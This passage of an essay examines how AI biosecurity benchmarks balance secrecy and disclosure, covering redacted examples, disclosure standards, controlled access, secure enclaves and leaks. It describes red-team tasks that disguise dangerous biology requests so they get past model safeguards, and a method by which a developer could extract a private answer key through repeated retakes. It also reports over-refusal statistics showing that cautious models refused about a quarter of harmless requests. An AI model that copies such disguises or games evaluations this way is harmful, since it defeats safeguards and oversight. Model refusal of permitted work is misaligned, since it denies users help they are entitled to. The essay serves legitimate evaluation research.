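A dispute over botulinum toxin shows how withholding information can hide a mistake. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of the toxin that existing antitoxins didn't neutralise. Because no treatment existed yet, the journal let them publish without putting the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database. As Lewis and colleagues point out, withholding the sequence also severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

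The parallel with benchmarks is close, because secrecy hides weak tests as well as dangerous ones. It also keeps the questions from defenders, such as researchers who want to check whether unlearning has worked.

Much of the case for secrecy draws on Bostrom's classification of information hazards, but he thinks the best response to such a hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information may far outweigh the harm. He also warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders say their dealings must stay private. An AI company that tests its own products has an interest in keeping an embarrassing test secret.

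Clumsy secrecy can also draw the attention it's supposed to prevent. Bostrom notes that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Benchmark developers could have this effect if they name a topic publicly but withhold every question on it. They could avoid this by leaving the topic out of the public description, but then readers wouldn't know that the test covered it.

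### Restricted questions in practice

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that keeps nearly all its tasks private. It tests whether AI agents, which can open files and use software, refuse dangerous biology requests. Fourteen specialists wrote its 107 tasks. In the 46 "Red-Team" tasks, the request looks like ordinary research but conceals a hazard that the agent can find only by analysing the attached data. The 61 "Routine" tasks are legitimate analyses adapted from published papers, though they often contain alarming words.

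The public can see one task of each kind, with its prompt and some descriptive metadata. Wintermute and colleagues restrict access to the full set, which they call "consistent with accepted biosecurity research practice". They cite no source for that practice and give no further reason. WMDP's makers, by contrast, published every question that survived their screening.

A good argument for restricting the Red-Team tasks, which Wintermute and colleagues don't make, is that the tasks show attackers how to disguise dangerous requests. The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, and these refused between 1 and 62 percent of the Red-Team attempts. Many of the disguises therefore get past the safeguards, and an attacker could copy them even if all the underlying biology were in textbooks.

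The Routine tasks seem less useful to an attacker, since each comes with a reference to a published paper. Preventing contamination might justify withholding them, but that reason is unrelated to weapons. They are also very important to the main result. The systems refused between 7 and 74 percent of Routine attempts, and nearly all refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team ones. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the safeguards react mostly to the wording of a request and often miss the real danger.

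Some of the Routine tasks may have deserved refusal. Wintermute and colleagues say that these tasks aren't "perfectly safe", and they report only an internal peer review of the benchmark. If the Routine tasks were screened and then published while the Red-Team tasks stayed private, outsiders could check half of the comparison without learning the disguises.

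## Publishing a description and a redacted example

A developer that keeps its questions private can still explain what kind of attacker the test concerns, how it scores the answers and how well experts did. It can also publish one question with the dangerous parts blanked out. Two sets of guidance for AI companies recommend this compromise, one from the industry and one from a group made up mostly of outside researchers.

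### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, sorts information about biological tests into three tiers according to who may see it. It presents the tiers as its member companies' preliminary thinking, drawn from discussions with experts. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create an information or attention hazard.

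The public tier covers the research question, the general field, the kind of test, the background of any human participants, the main results and the study's limitations. Developers should report their methods and results on public benchmarks in full. They should also publish one example question from each set they use, blanking out anything hazardous, such as the name of a virus.

The second tier is for trusted networks, which include government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and key vendors. It covers fully specified threat models, detailed methods and detailed analysis of the results. For threats that could do the most damage, the Forum would keep even these threat models mostly private.

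The third tier covers private datasets, specific weaknesses in a model, and the training data developers use to make a model better at biology tests. Private test questions go only to developers, evaluators and national security officials who need them for a decision. But a footnote suggests companies might sometimes share such questions through trusted networks, so the division between the second and third tiers is not strict.

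Under this scheme, the public would learn that the yeast benchmark tests troubleshooting and how the model and the experts scored. They would also see one question with the organism and medium removed. Other developers might learn what kind of beginner the benchmark was designed around and where that person is likely to get stuck. Only the developer, its evaluators and a few officials would see all 100 questions, so only they could discover that a question had a second correct answer.

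The Forum gives both safety and commercial reasons for some of these restrictions. It would keep training data private partly because of "proprietary concerns", and it says custom-built benchmarks may also be too proprietary to release. The companies behind the guidance benefit from both kinds of secrecy, and a reader who finds a detail missing can't tell whether it was withheld for safety or commercial reasons.

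### When the results decide how much to publish

Eight of the 18 kinds of information in the Forum's scheme carry an asterisk, which means their tier may change depending on the results. For example, developers should normally name the models they tested, but withhold a model's name if the test reveals a weakness that could significantly increase the risk, unless the model is already public.

The Forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. The developer is then telling the public not to worry, so outsiders need enough detail to check the claim. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the developer may publish only broad findings, such as the overall level of risk. Readers then need less persuading that the model is dangerous, and the details could show an attacker what the model can help with.

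Several leading developers are now in or near the second situation. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a SecureBio paper on which biology requests AI models refuse, summarises where they stood by mid-2026. Anthropic applied strong protections to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" for biological and chemical capability. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level, but Gemini 3 Pro reached an earlier alert threshold, and the company took precautions with both models.

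Under the rule, Anthropic and OpenAI could publish less about whether these models can help novices, since neither company claims that they can't. Readers would lose some evidence about the models, but at that point they most need to know whether the safeguards work, which requires different tests.

The companies still claim that their models lack some abilities, though. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 had not crossed its next threshold, which concerns help for experts and novel weapons. Under the Forum's rule, the tests behind that conclusion deserve the most openness. But a test for that kind of help probably contains some of the most hazardous questions that a company holds, and a safe example from it might be almost entirely redacted. A description can't resolve this conflict between openness and safety, so the developer would need to show the test to someone outside the company.

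The rule also doesn't cover a developer that applies safeguards because it can't rule out a danger. Such a developer has neither claimed that its model lacks the capability nor shown that the model has it. The developer could use this uncertainty to justify publishing very little. Deciding before testing what it would publish at each level of risk would make this harder.

### The STREAM standard

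STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is a checklist instead of a set of tiers. It has 28 criteria for what a model report should contain about its ChemBio benchmarks, in six groups: relevance to the threat, how the test was built and graded, how the testers drew out the model's best performance, the model's results, a comparison such as expert scores, and the interpretation. Some criteria apply only to certain tests, such as those with human graders. STREAM's eight authors included staff of SecureBio, which makes tests itself, and 23 outside experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies commented on drafts.

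A report scores 0.5 for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements, 1 for also meeting its further requirements, and 0 for missing the minimum. To check that different people would give similar scores, McCaslin and colleagues had five people grade two model reports using a near-final version of the criteria, and then clarified the wording.

STREAM gives credit only for information in the model report itself. If a company uses a public benchmark and leaves out the expert score, it loses the marks for that score even if the benchmark's own paper includes it. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for honestly describing a bad test.

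To meet the minimum for the example criterion, a developer has to publish one question or task from each benchmark with a sample answer. It can redact major parts if the rest still shows how complex the task is. For full credit, it also has to state whether the example is typical of the test in difficulty and relevance to the threat, and explain any differences.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented question and an answer that is almost entirely blanked out. They label the gaps to show what was removed, which in one case was four steps of a protocol and about 600 words. They also state that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty and has a typical level of technical detail.

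Labels like these would improve the redacted yeast question. The developer could replace "[DETAIL REMOVED]" with "[HOW THE STUDENT PREPARED THE MEDIUM, 5 WORDS]". A careful reader would then know that the preparation might matter, and might ask whether the answer key had allowed for it.

STREAM also has a rule for details that are too sensitive to publish even in this form. A report loses no marks for omitting them if the developer states that it has given them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party provides an attestation. The attestation's value depends on who gives it and how independent they are. McCaslin and colleagues flag the criteria where they expect developers to need this rule, but developers may use it for other criteria if they reasonably believe that publication would harm the public interest.

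This rule removes an incentive to publish something dangerous to get a better grade, but it makes the grade harder to interpret. A company that publishes an example and a company that only has an outside body vouch for one could get the same grade, even though only the first has shown readers anything. Graders could fix this by counting criteria met through publication separately from those met through attestation.

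### What developers actually disclosed

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* later applied STREAM to three of the most detailed model reports available: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its three authors had also co-written STREAM. Two of them graded most of the benchmarks independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment.

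They published counts for individual benchmarks instead of a total score for each company. The totals differ because not every criterion applies to every test.

| Model report | Benchmark | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, in an open-ended version | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench, its best result | 11 of 23 |
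| Gemini 2.5 Pro | VCT and WMDP, its best results | 5 of 19 |

None of the three reports included an example question from any benchmark. The graders suggest that the companies may have worried about hazards or contamination, or may not have thought of including one. OpenAI had published a redacted example in a 2024 study of AI and biological threats, which STREAM cites as a model, so at least one of the companies knew it could be done.

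The lack of an example mattered most for a private Anthropic benchmark of 33 questions on biological weapons. The report described the benchmark's subject in only a few phrases, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested factual knowledge or reasoning and planning. Publishing one question, even with every technical term removed, would have helped clarify this.

The companies also left out information that carried little or no risk. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When the graders added published expert scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the expert score for VCT came from a harder version of that test.

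OpenAI used an early version of VCT in which the model picks a single right answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 percent. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended method, which requires every right answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had named the format in its report but hadn't warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference between the models. It could have added that warning in one sentence without giving an attacker any information.

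These reports came out before STREAM, so the grades can't show whether it affected reporting. The sample also leaves out companies that published very little. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) rated Anthropic's chemical and biological reporting as highly detailed and Google DeepMind's as moderately detailed, and found none for DeepSeek's R1.

Readers can find a gap in a developer's testing from a plain list of tests, without seeing any of the questions. In its November 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic's evaluations for Claude Sonnet 4.5 focused on biology and did not cover chemical risk.

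### Describing a test by its structure

From a list of subject headings, readers can learn roughly what a test covers, but not why the developer chose those subjects or what it left out. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) tried to make the choice of questions traceable. They divided the whole course of an attack using bacteria into smaller and smaller parts until they reached questions that an attacker might ask.

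The framework has five levels. The bakery with the secret loaf could use the same structure:

| Level | In the bakery | Number in the real framework | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Make the dough | 9 | All of them |
| Element | Get the dough to rise | 27 | Full details for five of the nine categories |
| Task | Keep a sourdough starter alive | 117 | A few samples |
| Query | Why has a starter stopped bubbling? | 1,361 | A few samples |
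| Prompt | The exact wording given to the AI model | Left for later papers | A sample |

Ten biosecurity experts commented on a draft of the upper levels and listed the tasks. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical training in biology then wrote 2,991 queries, with at least three people working on each task. The non-experts imitated attackers without much training. The researchers removed queries that anyone could easily answer without an AI tool, merged duplicates, and set aside queries about terrorism in general, which left 1,361.

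One reason for this structure is that an overall score can mislead. Ackerman and colleagues give the example of a model that fails 75 percent of a benchmark's questions on tacit knowledge, while the 25 percent it gets right add up to fairly complete instructions for one task. A reader who saw only the score would be wrongly reassured. Grouping the questions by task would let the developer spot the problem. Outsiders who know the categories can also check whether the test covers the practical side of an attack as well as the science. Ackerman and colleagues thought earlier benchmarks had neglected the practical side.

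They were more cautious with the finer levels. After a review for information hazards, they left the details of four categories out of the public version and offered those details to people with an established record in AI safety. They restricted the full list of tasks to vetted users because it might serve as a step-by-step "blueprint". They also want a formal assessment before anyone shares the whole structure widely.

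They asked the experts for tasks that would remain core requirements for at least five years, so that the benchmark wouldn't go out of date quickly. A leaked list could therefore stay useful to an attacker for years, which adds to the case for restricting it.

The published material lets readers judge the test's scope and how its makers wrote it. But readers can't tell from a few samples whether the other queries are good, and the framework so far covers only bacteria.

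### Sorting biology by risk

A developer that decides to publish a redacted example still has to work out which words to remove. WMDP's reviewers relied on their own views of what was sensitive. *BioTIER*, released in July 2026, sets out a more explicit boundary. Marshall and colleagues sorted 542 requests that someone might make to an AI model into three levels:

- **Catastrophe avoidance** (249 requests) covers a very narrow band of the most dangerous knowledge. Models should refuse these requests from everyone except researchers checking the safeguards, and developers should remove the material from training data.
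- **Biomedical dual-use research** (149 requests) covers work that has real scientific uses but could also be misused. Models should answer only verified scientists.
- **Related biology** (144 requests) covers harmless knowledge, including general questions about subjects that sound dangerous. Models should answer anyone.

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the requests, and each request had to pass three rounds of expert review. *BioTIER* measures whether a model refuses a request, so a high score on its first two levels does not indicate how much the model knows.

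Marshall and colleagues propose these levels for deciding what models should refuse, what developers should leave out of training data and who should have access. A benchmark maker could adapt them to redact test questions, though Marshall and colleagues don't propose this. The maker would blank out first-level details, show second-level details only to vetted readers and leave third-level details visible. Reviewers would then have a written boundary to argue about, and could explain to outsiders why they had removed something.

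The harmless level may be the most useful for this purpose. Ten of its 24 themes are deliberately close to the boundary, so they show what a reviewer can safely leave in. The most cautious of the 52 AI models that Marshall and colleagues tested refused 96.4 percent of the requests in the first two levels, but also nearly a quarter of the harmless ones. A cautious reviewer could make the same mistake and blank out far more of an example than safety requires.

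Reviewers would still need judgment to apply the levels, because the levels apply to whole requests and redaction works on individual details. An organism and a laboratory method may each be harmless to mention but revealing together. Reviewers would have to read the whole redacted example and compare it with examples the developer had already published.

The *BioTIER* paper describes every theme and prints nine sample requests, and organisations with a record in AI safety research can ask for the data. But it replaces the names of dangerous themes with codes when it reports where the most cautious models failed. For each of the four models that refused most reliably, a single theme accounted for more than 40 percent of the dangerous requests that got through. Most of the 52 models answered every request in that theme. The paper therefore shows developers and the public that the industry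 shares a weakness without naming it.

### What the blanks hide

A heavily redacted example shows the form of a question quite well. The invented example in STREAM shows that the task calls for a long, multi-step protocol, which is much more demanding than choosing a fact from a list. It also shows roughly how much of the answer is missing and how hard the question is compared with the rest of the questions.

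Readers of a redacted question can't check whether the answer is correct or whether a web search would find it. Searching the web is an important test of whether an AI model adds anything. Ackerman and colleagues removed easily answered queries for this reason, but nobody could repeat that check on a question with its main terms missing.

Redaction also tends to remove the evidence that a question is relevant. The organism and the technique often connect the question to a threat, and a reviewer is likely to blank them out first. The reader then has to rely on the developer's statement that the question is typical.

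The two sets of guidance differ on which question to choose. The Forum says that public example tasks should be presented so that their low risk is clear. STREAM recommends telling readers whether the example is typical. A developer could satisfy both by printing a mild question and stating that the others are more sensitive. This would be honest, but it would tell readers little about the questions that matter most.

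A developer could also choose an example that suits its case. An easy-looking question would make its model's low score seem more reassuring or a high score less alarming. A developer that wanted credit for careful testing might instead pick its most realistic question. With 100 questions to choose from, it could probably find one for any of these purposes without saying anything false.

Choosing the example at random would prevent this. The developer could number its questions, give the list to an outside body before testing, and use a public lottery draw to choose which one to print. If that question was too dangerous to print even with redactions, the developer would draw again and report how many it had skipped, which would give readers a rough idea of how sensitive the test was. STREAM requires only a statement about whether the example is typical, not a random choice.

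Readers can't learn much about the quality of a whole test from one example, even a random one. Suppose a specialist sees one complete question, drawn at random from a large benchmark, and finds nothing wrong with it. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the share of faulty questions could still be as high as 95 percent, because a random question from a benchmark that bad would be sound one time in twenty. If the question were redacted, the specialist might not even be able to tell whether that one example was sound.

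*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that publishing one question poses little risk of contamination. But a company that published a new question with every model would gradually release the test. It could avoid this by using the same example each time.

### Whether a list of categories is itself a hazard

Benchmark makers differ in how much they publish about what their benchmarks cover. Ackerman and colleagues considered their categories and elements too general to add anything substantial to the published literature on biosecurity, but still withheld the details of four categories after their review. Marshall and colleagues published a short description of every theme in *BioTIER*. The two projects have different purposes, so neither choice shows that the other was wrong.

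A list of only the broadest categories is probably a weak attention hazard, because an attacker already knows that he has to make a weapon before he can use it. The risk rises as the list becomes more detailed, and rises further if the items are in order, because the list starts to resemble a plan, which was the concern about the 117 tasks.

The list also becomes more useful to an attacker if the developer adds results. Ackerman and colleagues asked their experts to rate how much AI could help with each task, from "None" to "Extensive". Publishing all the ratings would show an untrained person which steps a model was most likely to help with. A model's actual scores for each category could show the same thing and would be stronger evidence.

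However, scores by category are also among the most useful results a developer could publish, since an average can hide a serious strength in one area. A developer could publish the scores without saying which category each belongs to, much as Marshall and colleagues did with the themes that models failed to refuse. The yeast developer could list its four categories of broth, temperature, contamination and storage, and report separately that the model scored 92, 80, 68 and 40 percent on 25 questions each. Readers would learn that the model averaged 70 percent but was very good in one area and poor in another, without learning which areas these were.

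## Sharing the questions only with vetted users

A redacted example can't show whether the answer key is right, so someone outside the company has to read the real questions. Controlled access means choosing who reads them. The holder of a benchmark can send its questions to approved researchers, or keep them and run the test on a developer's model. A third option is to put the questions and the model together inside secure hardware, where neither the holder nor the developer can read the other's material.

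### Applying for the questions

Usually, an applicant explains who they are and what they want, the holder checks this, the applicant promises not to pass the material on, and the holder sends a file. The published terms differ in how much they require at each step.

WMDP's questions are public, but researchers have to apply for the biology papers that its makers used as hazardous text for unlearning. On SecureBio's request form, applicants list their institutions, or "N/A" if they have none, and everyone who might have access to the papers. Academics also name their supervisor. All applicants agree not to share the collection beyond that list without permission. SecureBio tells applicants to send an email if they hear nothing within 24 hours, which suggests that the checks are quick.

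These controls are light, but the hazard is also small, because a determined person could collect scientific papers without help. The form mainly stops a ready-made collection from spreading and records who has it.

The terms for *BioDisclose* are stricter. Applicants explain their purpose and their plans for the data, and should receive only the prompts they need. The benchmark has 480 prompts, built from 24 scenarios, four in each of six subject areas. Each scenario appears in four disguises, such as an academic text or a role-play, and each disguise has five versions. A researcher who wanted to know whether academic-sounding requests get past a model's safeguards in one subject would need 20 prompts (4 scenarios × 5 versions). If those leaked, the other 460 would still be secret.

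The smallest-subset rule works well for people who use a benchmark to test models but badly for people who want to test the benchmark itself, because some faults show up only across the whole set. The yeast specialist could not have discovered that "too hot" was the right answer suspiciously often if she had received only 20 of the 100 questions.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes SPIKE-Bench, a set of 631 prompts that ask AI models to design toxin proteins. The paper announced its release on GitHub, a code-sharing website, with each access request reviewed individually. Individual review lets a benchmark's holder deal sensibly with unusual cases, but applicants can't predict the result unless the holder also publishes its criteria.

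The prompts in SPIKE-Bench start from entries in a public protein database, so the models' answers may be more sensitive than the prompts. Quan and colleagues compared the answers with known toxins and found that the closest match was typically only about half identical to the answer, so the models weren't just copying the database. Software predicted that many of the answers would be toxic, though nobody made them in a laboratory. An access agreement that covered only the prompts would leave out the answers, which an approved user could generate in an afternoon.

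A user's stated purpose also gives little assurance unless someone checks it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, proposes risk levels for tools, criteria for legitimate users and ways to verify them. The framework is for software, but a benchmark holder has to make the same decisions about test questions.

### What SecureBio shares, and with whom

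SecureBio's tests are a useful case because they cover a range of hazards and AI companies use them widely. For the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, other experts then reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and the team removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322 questions. The team had also excluded a small part of virology that it judged too hazardous.

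The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) follows the same design but covers more dangerous material. According to SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it concerns practical work on pathogens whose potential misuse especially worried a panel of experts. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), which Reflection AI used for its Beam model, covers relatively harmless material.

| Test | Subject | Public status | Version that Reflection AI used |
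|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | Routine laboratory methods | Non-public in February 2026 | 21 August 2025, all 200 questions |
| VCT | Virology methods with possible misuse, without overtly hazardous material | Paper and scores public, questions not openly posted | 24 July 2026, the 107 of 279 questions that need no image |
| HPCT | Practical work on pathogens of high concern | Non-public in February 2026 | 9 July 2026, all 100 questions |

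The "non-public" label comes from *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), an account of SecureBio's year by two of its directors. They also report that SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several leading AI companies, so the label doesn't mean that only SecureBio has the questions.

Reflection AI ran the tests itself on Beam and twelve other models. Before marking the answers, the company removed a stray dollar sign that some models had copied from the instructions, which suggests it had the answer keys as well as the questions. For another SecureBio test, World-Class Biology, it used what it calls a "shared release" and had three AI models mark the answers against an expert rubric. The July releases of VCT and HPCT were therefore probably dated versions for approved organisations rather than public postings.

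If so, a company held the questions and probably the answers for the most hazardous of the three tests. The harmless MBCT was also non-public. SecureBio seems to consider hazard more when deciding what goes into each test than when deciding who may have it. Preventing contamination would be a good reason to restrict a harmless test, and a test that anyone can download is also hard to license.

The terms may also vary between applicants. In an early description of a planned test of practical laboratory questions, probably VCT, SecureBio said that the test would not be open access. It reserved the right to publish only part of the test or none of it, or to grant access on conditions that depended on the request. This lets SecureBio respond to new risks, but gives researchers very little basis for deciding whether to apply.

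Outside checking is also harder when a test changes between versions. The first VCT had 101 questions without images and the July 2026 version has 107, so at least six of those are new or changed. A specialist who had read only the 2025 questions could not fully check a score from the later test. SecureBio has promised to state in future reports which tests it holds privately, which it shares with collaborators and which are public. Those reports would be more useful if they also gave the version date of each test.

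### Grading access by hazard

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying access to pathogen data much more directly to hazard. It sorts newly created data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much each type might help an AI model learn something dangerous. Each level adds restrictions and keeps most of those from the level below.

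| Level | Data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | The holder manages access, keeps logs and limits how fast users can take data |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users prove their identity and log in with a physical key |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans | The holder approves the particular use, inside a secure environment |
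| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural ones | Users also pass screening in advance |

The secure environment at the top two levels is a trusted research environment. Researchers send their code to the data instead of downloading a copy, and a checker reviews the results before they leave the environment. OpenSAFELY works this way with health records in England. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as evidence that the approach can operate at scale, though not for training large AI models.

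They don't apply the levels to test questions, but a benchmark holder could do so by publishing screened questions, sending harder ones to researchers who have proved their identity, and keeping the most hazardous questions and their answer keys in a secure environment. The yeast specialist would read the full set on a monitored machine and take away only her conclusions.

However, the check on what leaves the environment would limit what she could report. To explain why question 41 has a second right answer, she would have to describe most of the question. A cautious checker might let her report that eight questions were faulty but not explain why, and the developer could then simply disagree. A second specialist working in the same environment could settle the dispute without either specialist publishing the questions.

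Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels preliminary and want more experiments on which data make models more dangerous. Some evidence already exists. For example, developers who left viral proteins out of one model's training data found that it did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. Benchmark holders have less evidence for deciding which questions belong at which level, and mostly rely on expert opinion.

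### When the holder runs the test

The holder can run the test itself instead of sending out the questions. SecureBio did this for GPT-5.5 before the model's release. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two versions of the model with the filter that normally blocks hazardous biology switched off. It put its questions to the model, marked the answers and published its own report.

The version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested, which lacked the filter, refused only 0.1 percent of the HPCT questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 35 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent. A researcher with all the questions but only ordinary access to Opus 4 would have collected mostly refusals and learned hardly anything about the model's knowledge. For closed models, approval from the holder of the questions may therefore be of little use unless the developer also cooperates.

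The questions still reach the developer's servers, where a dishonest company could save them. SecureBio forbids companies to train on its questions. When it runs a private test for a company, it also withholds the solutions and reports only summary statistics, so that the company can't work on particular questions. SecureBio says these procedures would prevent harmful misuse even if a company broke its contract.

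Summary statistics protect the answers only if the holder also limits the number of runs. If a dishonest yeast company could retake the 100-question test as often as it liked, it could have its server return prepared answers, change one answer, and see whether the total score changed by a point. Each question has 15 possible selections, so at most 14 retakes would reveal the right one, and fewer than 1,500 would reveal the whole answer key. With one run per model, the company would learn almost nothing about the answers.

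These problems do not arise with open-weight models, because the holder of the questions can download the model and run it on its own machines without sending the questions to anyone else. This is the safest way to test a model, and it is available only for open-weight models. They are therefore easier to check in this respect, although nobody can recall them after release.

Having the holder run the test doesn't help with research that needs the questions themselves, as the retraining attacks on unlearning did. SecureBio now puts all its model scores on a public dashboard, which covers nine companies and helps people follow trends, but readers can't see the questions or find out why a model got one wrong.

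### Keeping both the questions and the model secret

Secure hardware is meant for cases where the holder won't show the developer its questions and the developer won't hand over its model. In the yeast case it would work roughly like this:

1. The developer and the holder write a short program that loads the model, asks the 100 questions, marks the answers and outputs only the total. Both of them read the code.
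2. They start the program in an enclave, a protected area that the chip isolates and whose memory it encrypts, so that even the machine's administrator can't look inside.
3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program, a number that would change if anyone altered the code, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The developer and the holder each check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the program they agreed on. If it matches, they send in the model and the questions in encrypted form, and give the decryption keys only to the enclave.
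5. The program outputs "70 percent" and deletes everything else.

Computer scientists call the signed fingerprint an attestation, but it differs from the attestations in STREAM, where an independent body vouches for details it has seen. The chip confirms only that a particular program ran. If the answer key wrongly omits D, the enclave will apply it anyway. The developer and the holder also have to trust the chip's maker, and a mistake in their program could leak what they are trying to hide.

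The same method could fingerprint the tested model. If the developer later published the fingerprint of the model it put on sale, the holder could confirm that the two models' stored files were identical. The fingerprint would not cover filters or instructions the developer had added around the model.

Bloomfield and colleagues are cautious about this technology, which they call confidential computing. It needs specialised hardware that university researchers often can't get, and it adds cost and complexity. They also warn that keeping sensitive data hidden throughout a research project is an unsolved problem and may be impossible. That concern probably applies less to benchmarks, because running one fixed test is much simpler than an open-ended project.

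A more basic difficulty is that nobody can read the model's answers inside an enclave. The stray dollar sign in Reflection AI's tests would have caused correct answers to be marked wrong, and the company could fix this only because it had read the models' answers. In an enclave, the developer would have seen only a low score, and perhaps welcomed it. The program could count refusals and unreadable answers separately, but that would catch only the problems its writers had thought of. To catch others, the two sides would need to let a trusted person read a sample of the answers.

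### Leaks

Each approved user adds to the risk that the questions will leak. If each of 50 users independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. There are often more people with access than approvals, because a single WMDP application can cover a list of collaborators. Some people also know part of the test before any user applies. For VCT, these included 68 contributors, plus reviewers and the people who tried to answer the questions using web search.

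Holders can make leaks easier to trace. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest putting hidden marks in each copy to identify it and adding decoys, which are fake records that no honest user should need. In the yeast benchmark, one user's copy could say that the student left the flask "overnight" and another's "until morning". With ten such choices across the questions, the holder could distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies. Anyone who rewrote the questions would erase the marks, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in marks on biological data.

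After a breach, the holder can withdraw access, take the user to court and write new questions. These remedies are reasonable if the worry is that models will train on the test, but they come too late to stop an attacker from reading it. Against an attacker, their main value is to make other users more careful.

How much the objection matters depends on the questions. A few leaks of MBCT would be a nuisance. But if a single leak of a question could do serious harm, the holder should run the test itself rather than send the question to 50 people, however well it has vetted them.

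### Who gets approved

Holders of the questions may favour applicants from famous institutions, since a well-known name is the easiest thing to check. There is some evidence for this worry in American health research, where National Institutes of Health committees decide who may use genetic data from individual patients. Bloomfield and colleagues report that these committees can take months and that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary or aimed at blocking unpopular lines of study. Applicants also find it difficult or impossible to appeal.

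They propose writing objective rules, guaranteeing a date for each decision and letting applicants appeal to a neutral body. A benchmark holder could adopt the deadline immediately. Waiting times already vary a good deal. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form for using restricted material on a biology AI platform, says reviews may take up to 30 days, compared with the 24 hours for WMDP's papers.

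Some preference for institutions is defensible, though, because a university can discipline staff who break the rules. For hazardous questions, a fairer rule might let independent researchers apply with a sponsor who accepts responsibility for their conduct.

An applicant's nationality is harder to deal with. SecureBio follows export-control law, which can restrict what an American organisation sends abroad. A benchmark's holder might also refuse applicants from a rival country even where the law allowed sharing with them. In August 2026, NTI (2026) described a working group on biological evaluations with members from China, the EU, the UK and elsewhere. The group will compare published threat models and agree on terms, but will not exchange benchmark content.

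Supporters of controlled access can answer that excluding researchers doesn't require excluding models. Reflection AI ran HPCT on Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 without needing to show their makers the questions, because anyone can download these models. This answers the concern about safety testing, but it doesn't help a Chinese virologist who thinks a question is wrong. American researchers could also be excluded. The teams behind SPIKE-Bench and *BioDisclose* are mostly at Chinese institutions, so an American critic of those tests may need a Chinese holder's approval to see the questions.

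### Costs and critics

Controlled access costs more than posting a file, and the costs continue for as long as the benchmark is in use. A trusted research environment is much more expensive than a request form, and Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a shared one, with user fees to help maintain it. SecureBio earns money from licences and sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of its assessments. Academic teams have fewer ways to raise money, and a university may give them less credit for running an access system than for publishing a dataset. They could hand their questions to a larger organisation, although this would concentrate more of the field's tests in the same few organisations.

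That concentration matters because the holder also decides who gets to criticise its work. A benchmark maker could turn down a sceptic, or approve her on condition that it sees her article first, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it did so for safety or to avoid criticism. This is a problem even when the holder has good motives. While developing VCT, SecureBio noticed a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and it publicly asked how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard. An independent virologist ought to read the questions that produced those disagreements.

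SecureBio has a similar conflict with AI companies, which see its reports before publication. They can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. A holder of test questions could protect its critics in the same way by promising to remove only hazardous details from their work and letting someone else decide which details are hazardous.

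In such a small field, it may be difficult to find someone independent to hear appeals from researchers whom a benchmark holder has turned away. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* reports that the Forum, an industry body, supported VCT's development through its work with the AI Safety Fund, so it would be an awkward judge of a complaint about that test. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent government board to set the rules for pathogen data, because they think neither scientists nor their funding agencies are objective enough. A board like that could also hear these appeals.

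## How much would published questions help an attacker?

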